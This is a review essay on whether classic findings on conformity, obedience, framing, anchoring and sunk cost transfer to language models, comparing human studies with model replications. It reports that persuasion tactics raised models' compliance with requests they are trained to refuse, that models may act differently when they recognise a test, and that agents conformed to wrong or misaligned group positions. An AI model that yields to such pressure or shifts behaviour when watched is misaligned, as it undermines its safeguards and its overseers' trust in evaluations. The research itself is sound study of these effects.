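# When Findings from Human Social Psychology Hold for Language Models, and When They Mislead

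## The human experiments and what it means to repeat them on a model

Since at least 2022, researchers have run classic psychology experiments on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with the model in place of the human subject. Much of this work concerns four effects first found in people: conformity to a majority, obedience to authority, the influence of wording on choices (framing) and the influence of an arbitrary number on estimates (anchoring). In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) argues that models' susceptibility to pressure or wording matters to the engineers who build them, because models increasingly work as agents that make a series of decisions, interact in groups and process persuasive text.

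If human findings held for models, those engineers could draw on about seventy years of results instead of starting from scratch. *Transfer* means that a finding about people also holds for a language model, which presupposes that the human finding is sound. All four effects have held up in people, though their size varies a lot from study to study.

### Conformity and obedience in people

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which a college student compared lines in a group with six to eight others. One card showed a single line and another showed three, and each person in turn said aloud which of the three matched the first. People who faced no pressure erred less than 1% of the time. But the other members of the group were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The experiment measured the conformity rate, the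 share of these critical trials on which the student gave the majority's wrong answer. Across 123 students it was 36.8%.

Students varied widely around that average. About a quarter never yielded, while some yielded nearly every time. They erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but larger majorities added little. With a partner who answered correctly, students made a fourth as many errors.

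Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 line-task experiments with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The average conformity rate was 29%, and single studies ranged from 0% to 60%. Strict replications, with Asch's own lines and live confederates (accomplices who pose as subjects), averaged 25%. In the United States the rate had declined since the 1950s, and countries with more collectivist values tended to show higher rates. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, ran the task again with students in Bern and got 33%, or 25% when they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. The effect is dependable in people, but the rate varies with the decade, the country and whether correct answers are paid.

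Obedience varies even more. Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from around New Haven for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. Each man acted as "teacher" and read word pairs to a "learner", a confederate strapped into a chair in the next room. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next in a row of 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. In this version, the learner made no protest until he pounded on the wall at 300 volts. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. A teacher who balked heard up to four fixed prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." If he refused after the fourth, the session ended.

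Milgram scored each man from 0 to 30 by the highest switch he pressed, and counted those who scored 30 as obedient. Twenty-six of the 40 (65%) did, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Fourteen psychology students who had read a description of the procedure had predicted, on average, that 1.2% would go to the end.

The 65% figure comes from one version of Milgram's experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% continued to the last switch. Among teachers who could choose the shock level themselves, 1 of 40 did so, compared with 37 of 40 when the teacher only read out the words and a confederate pressed the switches. Researchers who have reexamined Milgram's recordings also dispute whether "obedience" is the right word for what the participants were doing.

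Ethical rules now prevent a full repeat of Milgram's experiment. According to Uzelac and Yang's *Obedience to Authority*, the psychologist Jerry Burger stopped his 2009 version at 150 volts because most of Milgram's subjects who passed that point had gone all the way. In Burger's study 70% were willing to pass it, against 82.5% in the comparable condition of the 1960s, a difference that was not statistically significant. A Polish study of 2017 got 90% with a similar method. In Grzyb and Dolinski's *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), 36 of 40 people again went to 150 volts in the condition closest to Milgram's. FORRT's *Replicating Milgram*, an entry in a register of replications, lists another success from 2025, in which neither the location nor the framing of the study made much difference. In Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock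 Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris count 20 replications of varying fidelity. These results are good evidence that many people follow such orders, but weaker evidence for Milgram's 65%, because researchers who stop at 150 volts have to infer what would have happened at 450.

### Framing and anchoring in people

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read the same options described as deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that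 all 600 would. Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400, but 72% chose the sure option when it was described as lives saved and 22% when it was described as deaths.

The outcome measure is the difference between those two shares, 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50. It would be close to 0 if wording made no difference. Because the measure compares two groups who read different versions, it describes a population, and no single person in the experiment displays a framing effect.

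The best-known demonstration of anchoring also comes from Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 after the 10 and 45 after the 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel.

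Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman later proposed an index, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), that puts such results on a common scale:

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the medians lie 45 − 25 = 20 points apart and the anchors 65 − 10 = 55 points apart, so the index is 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. The index is 0 if the anchor has no effect on the median and 1 if people repeat the anchor. The formula uses medians because a few extreme guesses can shift a mean substantially. Over a set of general-knowledge questions, Jacowitz and Kahneman found an average index of about 0.49, so estimates moved roughly half the distance between the anchors. Bose uses this value as the human baseline for models.

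Richard Klein and colleagues tested both effects in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), which ran the same set of short experiments on 36 samples totaling more than 6,000 participants. Both effects appeared again, but the framing effect was smaller than in the original study and the anchoring effect was larger.

### How a model produces an answer

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, the weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). That text includes descriptions of the experiments above and their results. Researchers call this *contamination*, and Asch's subjects in the 1950s had no comparable exposure. After the first stage, the model continues whatever text it receives. In the second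 stage, *post-training*, developers adjust the weights further so that the model behaves like an assistant, which includes following instructions, giving answers that human raters like and refusing some requests.

The model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, write it as p(wᵢ | w₁w₂…wᵢ₋₁), the probability of word i given all the words before it. To generate text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token, and higher values make it more likely to draw less probable ones.

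Suppose a model must answer A, B or C in a line-matching task, and after reading the prompt it gives probability 0.7 to B, 0.3 to C and 0 to A. A thousand runs would yield about 700 Bs and 300 Cs. When there are only a few possible answers, researchers can skip the runs and read the probabilities directly. Aher and colleagues divide the probability of each permitted answer by the sum over all permitted answers, which gives the shares that an unlimited number of runs would produce. This is harder with models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the final answer depends on reasoning that can differ from run to run. Even then, the variation comes from sampling repeatedly from one model with fixed weights.

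A thousand runs are therefore very unlike a thousand subjects. They make the estimate of 0.7 more precise but give no information about other models or other wordings of the prompt. In Asch's experiment, about 25% of the students never went along with the majority in the 12 critical trials. If every student had independently given the majority's answer with the average probability of 36.8% on each trial, only about 0.4% (0.632¹²) would have held out. The human average comes from a mixture of people, some steadfast and some pliable. A model that gives the wrong answer in 36.8% of independent runs matches that average without containing any such mixture.

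This can invalidate an experiment as well as complicate the statistics. Bose stresses that the 41,904 trials in his data are "not independent samples", and gives an example from work on false consensus, the human habit of overestimating how many others share one's preferences. Each run of the model stated a preference and estimated what percentage of respondents would agree. The other respondents were further runs of the same model, and they agreed with one another far more than people do. The model's estimates would have been sensible for a human crowd, but here they were too low by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points, the reverse of the human error. Bose calls this population collapse and treats the result as an artefact. He proposes scoring the estimates against an outside population.

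Researchers can vary the runs by changing the names in the prompt or by adding a *persona*, a description of a character or trait for the model to adopt. This helps show how a model responds to different descriptions, but researchers need human data to check whether the answers vary the way real people's would.

### One port, step by step

A *port* is a human experiment adapted into prompts that a model can answer. Bose's port of the line experiment is a convenient example because its design also covers framing and anchoring.

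The system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before anything else, gives the model a role in a group and describes its task. In the *named* condition, it also states that the model is taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. In the *blind* condition, it presents the same task as routine group work and uses no psychological vocabulary. Some runs put a persona before this text, such as a sentence describing the model as someone who "values group harmony highly".

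The model gets a text version of the line task, with the lengths in units, so it compares written descriptions, whereas Asch's students judged the lines by eye. In a second version, the model has to match strings of invented symbols instead of lines. The lines are *textbook content* that a model may have seen many times in training, so Bose includes the symbols as *invented content* that has the same structure but that the model is unlikely to have seen.

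Five peers answer before the model does. They are fixed text in a shared transcript, and on critical trials all five give the same wrong answer. Asch's confederates also followed a script, so the model version is close to the original in this respect. Using fixed text also keeps the peers identical from run to run, which would be difficult if other models played them.

The model must reply in JSON, a structured format, so that a program can extract its answer and compare it with the majority's. As in the human experiment, the score is the number of critical trials on which the model gave the majority's wrong answer, divided by the number of critical trials that produced a usable answer. If none of 120 usable answers follows the majority, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 3.1%. This interval accounts only for random variation in one model's answers to one set of prompts.

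Errors a model makes with no peers present and its refusals both deserve more attention in scoring than they usually get. Asch's students hardly ever erred alone, but one of the models in Bose's study got up to 10% of the symbol problems wrong without any pressure. These errors can be mistaken for conformity unless the researcher allows for them. Models also sometimes decline a task, which Bose records as a separate outcome. In another adapted experiment, in which the model divided points between two groups, his software at first recorded refusals as unreadable answers because they contained curly apostrophes and the software was looking for straight ones. The bug hid the experiment's main result until he fixed it.

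Even a careful replication of Asch's experiment on a model omits much of the original social situation. Asch's students answered aloud in front of people they might meet again. In interviews afterwards, some who had yielded told Asch that they took their disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves, which they had to hide. The model receives a page of text and returns a short string. If it goes along with the majority, most of the factors psychologists have used to explain human conformity are absent.

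### What a claim of transfer asserts

How much that loss matters depends on what someone wants to claim. The most modest claim is that the effect runs in the same direction in the model as in people. A model meets this standard if it picks the sure programme more often when the prompt mentions lives saved than when it mentions deaths, whether the gap is 0.05 or 0.95. The standard is easy to meet, particularly for conformity and anchoring, where any tendency to repeat what is already in the prompt will shift the result in the same direction as in people.

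Claiming that an effect is the same size in a model as in people requires a human number for comparison, and that number varies between studies and conditions. Bose sets the human baseline for conformity at about 37%, from the original study. A model that followed the majority 25% of the time would fall well short of this but exactly match the strict replications that Bond and Smith collected. For obedience, the human figure is 65% in Milgram's first study and 43.6% across his pooled conditions. Sizes can also match by accident. A model that ignored the anchor on half of the questions and repeated it on the other half would have an average index of 0.5, almost the human value, even though the anchor never pulled any answer only part of the way.

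The hardest claim to establish is that the effect has the same cause in models as in people. Much of the practical value of human research depends on this claim, because knowing the cause lets one predict what will happen when the situation changes. In people, one honest partner removes most of the pressure of a majority, and Milgram's obedience count fell from 26 of 40 to 12 of 40 when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate. An engineer who adds one dissenting agent to a group of models, hoping to protect the group from a shared mistake, is assuming that the human pattern carries over. A matching conformity rate does little to support that assumption. Better evidence would come from varying the number of peers and the presence of a partner, and finding that the model's conformity rises and falls as people's does.

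Comparing causes is even harder because the causes of human conformity are still partly unsettled. The Noba Project's textbook chapter *Conformity and Obedience* separates normative influence (going along to gain approval) from informational influence (treating other people's answers as evidence). The chapter reports that people conform less when the group cannot hear their answers, as normative influence would predict. Bond and Smith expected the same result but found no significant difference across the studies they pooled.

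These claims all use findings about people to predict models. Related research tries to use models to predict people, so that a model could stand in for human subjects in a survey or pilot study. The two are easy to confuse because they use the same experiments. In Aher and colleagues' version of Milgram's shock study, the prompt begins a written record of what a participant named Ms. Wagner did in a study of memory and learning. A program fills in the learner's and the experimenter's parts, and the model fills in Ms. Wagner's. In one sample record, she presses the stop button at 315 volts. That record is a third-person prediction of a person's behaviour, and such a prediction could be accurate because the model was trained on descriptions of Milgram's study.

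The same model might write that Ms. Wagner went on to 450 volts, yet refuse to give a shock when the prompt puts it in control of the switches. How well a model simulates people is therefore poor evidence of how it would respond itself, and vice versa. When Aher and colleagues asked recent models to play a crowd of ordinary people guessing obscure quantities, most of the simulated people gave the melting point of aluminium as exactly 660 °C. This is a poor imitation of a crowd, but it doesn't show how far a misleading number or a wrong majority would move the model's own answer.

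## The view that models have learned human social responses

The most optimistic view about applying human findings to language models is that models learn human social responses from their training text. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) call the result "parahuman" psychology in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. The group includes Robert Cialdini, a psychologist known for his research on persuasion.

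Meincke and colleagues think the two stages of training are the most plausible explanation for why persuasion works on models, but they don't claim to know exactly why it does. Human writing, from textbooks to social media, contains many passages in which people defer to experts, stick to commitments and treat members of their own group more leniently than strangers. A model that learns to predict this text also learns which responses usually follow which social cues. Then, in post-training, human raters reward answers that seem polite, helpful and cooperative, and may unintentionally reward giving way to social pressure too.

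"Parahuman" describes only behaviour. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, explains that models act as if they wanted to fit in or respected expertise, without implying that they feel anything. A model's lack of an audience to be embarrassed in front of is therefore no objection. Human text also records when people give in to social pressure, so a model could have learned that people follow a majority but do so less once somebody dissents. If so, engineers could rely on human research about what weakens an effect, even though the model has none of the human motives.

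Giordano De Marzo, who studies groups of AI agents at the University of Konstanz, applies similar reasoning to whole populations of models. In an interview for *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), he points out that psychologists and sociologists have spent a century describing conformity, the formation of norms and group polarization (the tendency of discussion to make a group's position more extreme). He considers this knowledge "directly usable for anticipating failure modes in AI agent populations". He says that most individual people are peaceful and reasonable, yet human groups produce mobs, panics and wars. By the same logic, developers who test models one at a time learn little about what many models will do together. In De Marzo's simulations, conformity led groups of individually well-aligned agents to settle on misaligned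 positions. He also warns against reading too much into majority-following, which he considers a basic part of coordination but not proof that agents can collaborate on complex tasks.

### What the account predicts

If models get their social responses from human text, the effects should run in the same direction as in people. They should also appear in models from different developers and persist in newer models, because all of these models are trained on human writing and human ratings.

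The persuasion study supports this view. It covered 126,000 conversations with three reasoning models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Persuasive messages raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% on requests that developers train models to refuse, and compliance rose in all three models. Meincke and colleagues matched each persuasive message with a control of similar length and tone, so longer prompts alone can't explain the increase.

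The increase was smaller than in the group's earlier study of an older model. But that study also used an easier request, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the newer models. The experiment had no human participants, so it supports the view that the effect has the same direction in models as in people, but leaves open whether it is the same size.

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models sometimes detect an attempt at persuasion and do the opposite, which sharply reduces compliance. They see this as another human parallel, because people also resist tactics they notice. The parallel is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to test. If compliance and resistance both count as human-like, researchers need to state in advance which attempts a model will detect.

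### Many experiments at once

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 published experiments in psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. In these experiments, participants read about an invented situation and report how they would respond. The study is the best-known evidence on how widely human effects carry over to models, which a study of persuasion alone can't show. Cui and colleagues were testing whether models could replace human participants, but their results also bear on transfer, because models that have learned human responses should produce them when they take a participant's place.

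Depending on the model, 73% to 81% of main effects replicated, meaning that a single factor made a significant difference in the same direction as in people. The rate for interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, was 46% to 63%. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the team ran nearly 700 tests of main effects and over 160 of interactions. They also added explanations to the materials when models struggled with familiar social concepts, and added constraints when a model kept giving identical answers. These changes may have helped some of the effects replicate.

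*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication rate of 81%, but it also reports that models produced a significant effect in 68% to 83% of cases where the original studies had found none. The second result makes the replication rate much weaker evidence that models have learned human social responses.

If 50 of 100 hypotheses are true of people, a model that returns a significant effect for 80% of the true ones and 75% of the false ones will produce 40 correct positives and about 38 incorrect ones. Both rates are within the ranges that Cui and colleagues found. Only about 52% of the model's positive results will be true of people, compared with 50% of hypotheses picked at random, so a significant effect in such a model is almost no evidence that people show the effect.

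The replication rate is still some evidence that models tend to get the direction of effects right. If they picked directions at random, about half of their significant effects would run the wrong way, and they could not have matched as many human effects as they did. Cui and colleagues also suggest that some of the extra positives may be real but small effects that the original studies missed because their participants' answers varied more than the models' answers.

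In a related explanation, Li told Tsinghua University that repeated calls go to essentially the same model, so answers vary less within each group than they do among people, and the differences between groups are larger. Low variation may also be part of why standardized effect sizes were two to three times as large as in people. If a message raises average ratings by 0.2 points in both people and a model, but the standard deviation is 1 point among people and 0.4 in the model, the standardized effect is 0.2 in people and 0.5 in the model. The model looks two and a half times as responsive even though its average moved by the same amount. An engineer who wants to know how far a model will shift therefore needs the raw change as well.

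The gap between main effects and interactions is even wider in marketing research. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play 19,447 personas in 45 published studies. It reproduced 76% of 111 main effects but only about 27% of 22 interactions. Interactions are often hard to replicate in people too, but engineers would use them to predict when an effect will grow or disappear, which is where the parahuman account should be most useful.

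A match in size can also mislead, particularly when the human effect is close to zero. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 70 US survey experiments. They counted a prediction as a match if it fell within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. GPT-4 matched 58 of 156 effects. But predicting zero every time would have matched 42 of those 58, and a simulation with the same noise as GPT-4's predictions but no response to the experimental treatment would have matched about 61 of the 156.

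GPT-4 clearly predicted some real human effects, though far fewer than the raw count of matches suggests. The better evidence is the 16 effects that it matched and a prediction of zero did not. An unresponsive simulation would have matched fewer than two such effects.

### Does an experiment lead to the same conclusions?

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, compared three models with the 522 human participants in a single experiment. The participants rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw only the headlines, while the other also saw an AI-generated credibility label. For every human rating, Hoq and Weninger gave the models a description of the participant, the headline and the label if there was one, and asked for a rating. They then applied the same statistical analysis to the human and model ratings.

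| Measure | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 (9B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between ratings of headlines from one's own side and the other side, in points | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | about 0 |
| Effect of the credibility label (partial eta squared) | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.168 |
| Variation in the label's effect by political affiliation (partial eta squared) | 0.002 | negligible | 0.008 | 0.011 |

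Partial eta squared is the share of variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. The label shifted ratings in the human direction in all three models, but by very different amounts. By this measure, Llama's effect was 56 times the human one. A researcher who tested only Llama would conclude that credibility labels matter a great deal and that political loyalty doesn't matter at all. With GPT-5.2, the same researcher would reach roughly the right conclusions but miss the small differences between political groups.

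GPT-5.2 was the most capable of the three, but the evidence is mixed on whether models resemble people more closely as they improve. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which used nine experiments in operations management, newer and larger models generally did better. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model reproduced seven of the nine, while the 7-billion-parameter version failed on six. But in *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models through 12 classic studies and found that larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones. Liu and colleagues compared effect sizes as well as conclusions, and their models came from several developers, which may explain some of the disagreement.

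Both comparisons raise a difficulty for De Marzo's argument, which hopes to apply human findings about groups to language models. The operations experiments that were hardest for models involved several interacting decision makers, and in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, models did worse on games of strategy than on social psychology. Human findings about groups may therefore be especially risky to carry over.

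### Effects that are missing, reversed or much too large

Defenders of the parahuman account can accept some mismatch in effect size, but they have more trouble explaining why the match is so uneven. Liu and colleagues found that models tended either to reproduce a human effect closely or to miss it almost entirely. The correlation between human and model effect sizes never exceeded 0.31, while an ideal replication with human participants would have reached about 0.93. Some models got the typical size of effects about right, but their strongest effects were not the ones that are strongest in people.

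GPT-4's predictions for the 70 survey experiments did much better, with a correlation of 0.81. The two projects used different models and experiments, which could explain the gap. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 predicted how Americans would respond, while Liu and colleagues' models answered trial by trial as participants, and a model that predicts people well may not behave like them.

Some human effects don't appear in language models. Bose found no sunk cost effect, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project because of what has already been spent. Other effects are much weaker than in people. Shao and colleagues recreated with language models an experiment on 4,003 Americans, in which the treatment group read that 79% of their fellow citizens think people should try to fight global warming. In the human experiment, the message raised estimates of how much others support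 climate action by 0.351 standard deviations. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 played the same respondents, its estimates rose by only 0.065. All five models that answered this question showed a smaller effect than people did, and the lowest result, −0.075, was in the opposite direction.

Claude captured who would respond more strongly, but it greatly underestimated the average change. The personas that had most underestimated public support raised their estimates the most, in nearly the same proportion as the human respondents.

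In Shao and colleagues' other experiment, groups of five people held a discussion in which each member knew facts the others lacked. An AI facilitator raised the number of facts they shared by 2.9 out of 30. When Claude played all five members, the facilitator added about one fact. Claude's groups already shared 27 of the 30 facts without help, which left little to add. An engineer who added a facilitator because of the human research would have been solving a problem these groups barely had. With a Mistral model in the five roles, the facilitator reduced the number of shared facts by 1.8. Part of that reversal may be measurement error, because when a research assistant recounted the members' facts by hand in five Mistral groups, the difference shifted by 1.17 facts in the facilitator's favour.

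Post-training could explain some of these failures. Cui and colleagues found lower replication rates for experiments on race, gender and ethics, and according to Tsinghua University, the models tended to give ethically "safe" answers even when told to ignore social norms. Li attributes this to developers' safeguards. But Meincke and colleagues partly attribute models' susceptibility to social pressure to post-training as well. If post-training can strengthen or suppress a human response, defenders of the account can explain almost any result after the fact. A more demanding test would be to predict which effects post-training will strengthen or weaken, then run the same experiments on a model before and after post-training.

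## The view that models recall or act out famous experiments

Descriptions of Asch's line experiment appear throughout psychology textbooks, lecture notes and web pages, and nearly all of them give the result. A model that follows a wrong majority in a version of the experiment may be reproducing what it has read about Asch's students, and might ignore a wrong majority anywhere else. Sceptics think this could explain much of the apparent resemblance between models and people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), for instance, argues that models can't simulate people in situations too far from their training text, and that they respond differently from people when a small rewording changes a question's meaning.

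The objection matters to engineers because agents at work are not taking part in a famous experiment. If an effect appears only when a model recognises Asch's study, it is little help in predicting how a group of agents will handle a shared mistake.

### Three explanations for a successful replication

A model that gives the majority's wrong answer may have a standing tendency to defer to majorities, as the parahuman account proposes. It may instead be recalling published results, because the experiment's materials and outcome often appeared together in its training data. Or it may recognize the experiment and imitate its subjects. Bose links this last possibility to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves.

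If a model has a standing tendency to conform, it should follow the majority at a similar rate whether or not the prompt names the experiment, and whether the material comes from a textbook or is invented. Some evidence from humans supports this expectation. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 people, in which stating the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. This result runs against a long-standing worry among psychologists about demand characteristics, the cues that let subjects guess what a study is about and behave accordingly. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) notes that psychologists usually keep subjects unaware of a study's exact purpose for this reason.

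Recall should depend mainly on the content of the prompt. Asch's lines or the disease that threatens 600 people could trigger it even if the prompt doesn't name the experiment, but invented symbols could not. Naming the experiment might make recall more likely, but the effect should still be larger with textbook content. The effect should also be close to the published size, which for conformity is about 37%.

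To act out an experiment, a model must first identify it. If the prompt names the experiment, the effect should appear with both textbook and invented content. If the prompt doesn't name it, the effect should appear only if the model recognises the experiment from its structure, which is easier when the content is familiar. The effect could be almost any size, since a model can learn that people conform without learning, or reproducing, how often they do.

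Blind prompts with invented content are therefore the best test for a standing tendency, because neither recall nor acting should produce much of an effect there. Named prompts with invented content are the most useful for separating recall from acting.

### Bose's crossed design

Bose ran each of the four combinations of prompt and content with no persona, with an agreeable persona, and with a disagreeable persona described as skeptical and "comfortable disagreeing with others". This gave 12 cells per experiment. Each cell had 20 runs of 8 to 12 items, leaving 120 to 160 usable answers after he removed refusals and unreadable replies.

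He replaced Asch's lines with symbols and the general-knowledge quantities in the anchoring task with made-up commodities. He also replaced the disease outbreak in the framing problem with a fictional logistics failure, and the usual business cases in the sunk cost task with invented projects.

Bose tested conformity on three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The other experiments used gpt-oss-120B alone. He chose his measures and human baselines before collecting data. He adapted seven experiments for language models, but two of the adaptations failed, and the main result of a third, on favouritism between groups, was refusals.

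The table gives the other four. The rows without a persona are the fairest test, because a model given the agreeable persona is told to value group harmony, which is close to being told to conform.

| Measure and model | People | Blind, textbook | Blind, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity rate, Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Conformity rate, Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
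| Conformity rate, gpt-oss-120B | 37% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% |
| Conformity rate, Llama 3.3 70B with agreeable persona | 37% | not reported | not reported | 46.2% | 3.8% |
| Conformity rate, gpt-oss-120B with agreeable persona | 37% | not reported | not reported | 96.7% | 85.8% |
| Anchoring index, gpt-oss-120B | 0.49 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 0.000 | 1.010 |
| Framing effect, gpt-oss-120B | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.787 |
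| Sunk cost effect, gpt-oss-120B | 0.35 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

### Conformity and framing

The blind conformity results are evidence against both a standing tendency to conform and simple recall of Asch's findings. Five peers unanimously gave the wrong answer to Asch's own problem, and none of the models followed them in more than 1% of trials. Line matching is very easy for these models when the prompt states the lengths, so the result doesn't show that they would resist a majority on harder questions. But the task was also easy for Asch's students, who yielded on more than a third of the critical trials.

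Naming the experiment made almost no difference to the Llama models, but it raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity from 0% to 83.3% on the lines and 39.2% on the symbols. Acting out the experiment is the best explanation of the three, because gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the experiment was named, did so even on unfamiliar content, and conformed on the lines at more than twice the published rate. In some of its conforming answers, the model stated the correct length, then overrode it and wrote that it was following the group. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but they make it unlikely that it misread the lines.

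In people, the name would probably have had the opposite effect. A student who knew that this was Asch's experiment would have known that the others were confederates, and would have had little reason to trust them or fear their disapproval. A match in effect size can also mislead. A researcher who ran only the named prompt with symbols would have found a conformity rate of 39.2% and reported a nearly perfect replication of the human rate, even though the model never conforms on the same task without the label.

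Llama 3.3 70B looks more like a case of recall. With the named prompt and the agreeable persona, it followed the majority on 46.2% of the line problems but only 3.8% of the symbol problems, so the effect in the invented version was about 8% of the original. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120B kept 89% of the effect. Llama found the symbols harder, getting up to 10% of them wrong with no peers present, and Bose warns that this makes the models harder to compare. But extra errors would tend to raise Llama's apparent conformity on the symbols, so they don't easily explain the drop.

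In the framing experiment, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the sure option in blind prompts, however Bose described the outcomes. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) report that simulated participants in HumanStudy-Bench also often preferred the sure option under both wordings of the original disease problem. That problem is one of the best-known examples in psychology, so if familiar wording were enough to trigger recall, the simulated participants should have shown a framing effect.

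With the named prompt, 99.4% of gpt-oss-120B's answers to the disease problem favoured the sure option when the prompt mentioned lives saved, and 37.5% did when it mentioned deaths. The percentages in the original human study were 72% and 22%. The model's gap of 61.9 percentage points is fairly close to the human gap of 50, but the model was not reproducing the published figures. The effect was also larger on the invented logistics problem, at 78.7 points, when it should have been smaller if the model were recalling the original result.

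Adding one sentence that gave the model a disagreeable persona reversed the framing effect in named prompts, to −0.319 on the textbook problem and −0.456 on the invented one. In blind prompts, the persona cut the share of sure choices from nearly 100% to around half under both wordings. Bose treats the persona as an instruction to the model and doubts that it shows anything about a disagreeable personality.

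### Anchoring and sunk cost

Anchoring followed a different pattern, and naming the experiment made little difference. On general-knowledge questions, the median index was 0.000 in all six combinations of label and persona, because the model recalled the answer. On invented quantities, the median ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, meaning the model more or less repeated the anchor.

These results rule out recall and acting as general explanations. A model recalling the published anchoring effect should have shown it on textbook questions, and a model acting as a typical subject should have shown it after reading that it was in a study of anchoring bias. The results on invented questions suggest a stable response, but Bose points out that the anchor was the only information the prompt gave about an unknown quantity, so using it may have been reasonable.

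The anchoring experiment also shows a weakness in comparing textbook content with invented content. Replacing the textbook questions with invented ones removed the familiar materials, but it also meant that the model no longer knew the answers. This second change probably caused the large difference between the columns, so the difference has little to do with contamination.

Sunk cost effects were exactly zero in nine of the 12 cells and within 0.019 of zero in the other three. Bose cites separate tests by Pagliaro in which eight models also showed weak or negligible sunk cost effects. Bose's own vignettes said that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which made the sensible answer easy to find. Even so, sunk cost is a standard textbook bias, and gpt-oss-120B did not display it when the bias was named, although the same model acted out Asch's result when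 told about that experiment. Information about how subjects behave is therefore not enough to make a model behave the same way.

### What the label might be doing

Bose's results are strong evidence that naming an experiment can create an effect, but weaker evidence of how often this happens. Only gpt-oss-120B was tested in all the experiments, and the conformity results show how much models can differ. All three models date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. The framing comparison is even narrower, because it used only one scenario for each kind of content. Random variation in the answers would not readily explain the gap between 0.619 and 0.787, but some detail of the logistics story could. Several invented scenarios would be needed to show that unfamiliar content strengthens the effect.

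The label in the named prompt, "Asch conformity experiment", is also ambiguous, because a model trained to follow instructions might take the word "conformity" as a hint to conform. That would produce the same jump from 0% to 83.3% without any knowledge of Asch.

Invented content makes it unlikely that a model is recalling particular materials or percentages. But the model may have learned the abstract pattern that framing experiments produce different choices for gains and losses, and could apply it to any story. Bose suggests that the model might even apply the pattern more freely to new content, where it has no memorised answer to give instead.

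He proposes using wrong labels to separate these readings, but has not yet run the test. A researcher could give the model Asch's line task, with the same five mistaken peers, but tell it that the study was about framing. If the word "conformity" was working as an instruction, the rate should fall back towards 0%. If mentioning any psychology study is enough for the model to recognise Asch's experiment from its structure, the rate should stay high.

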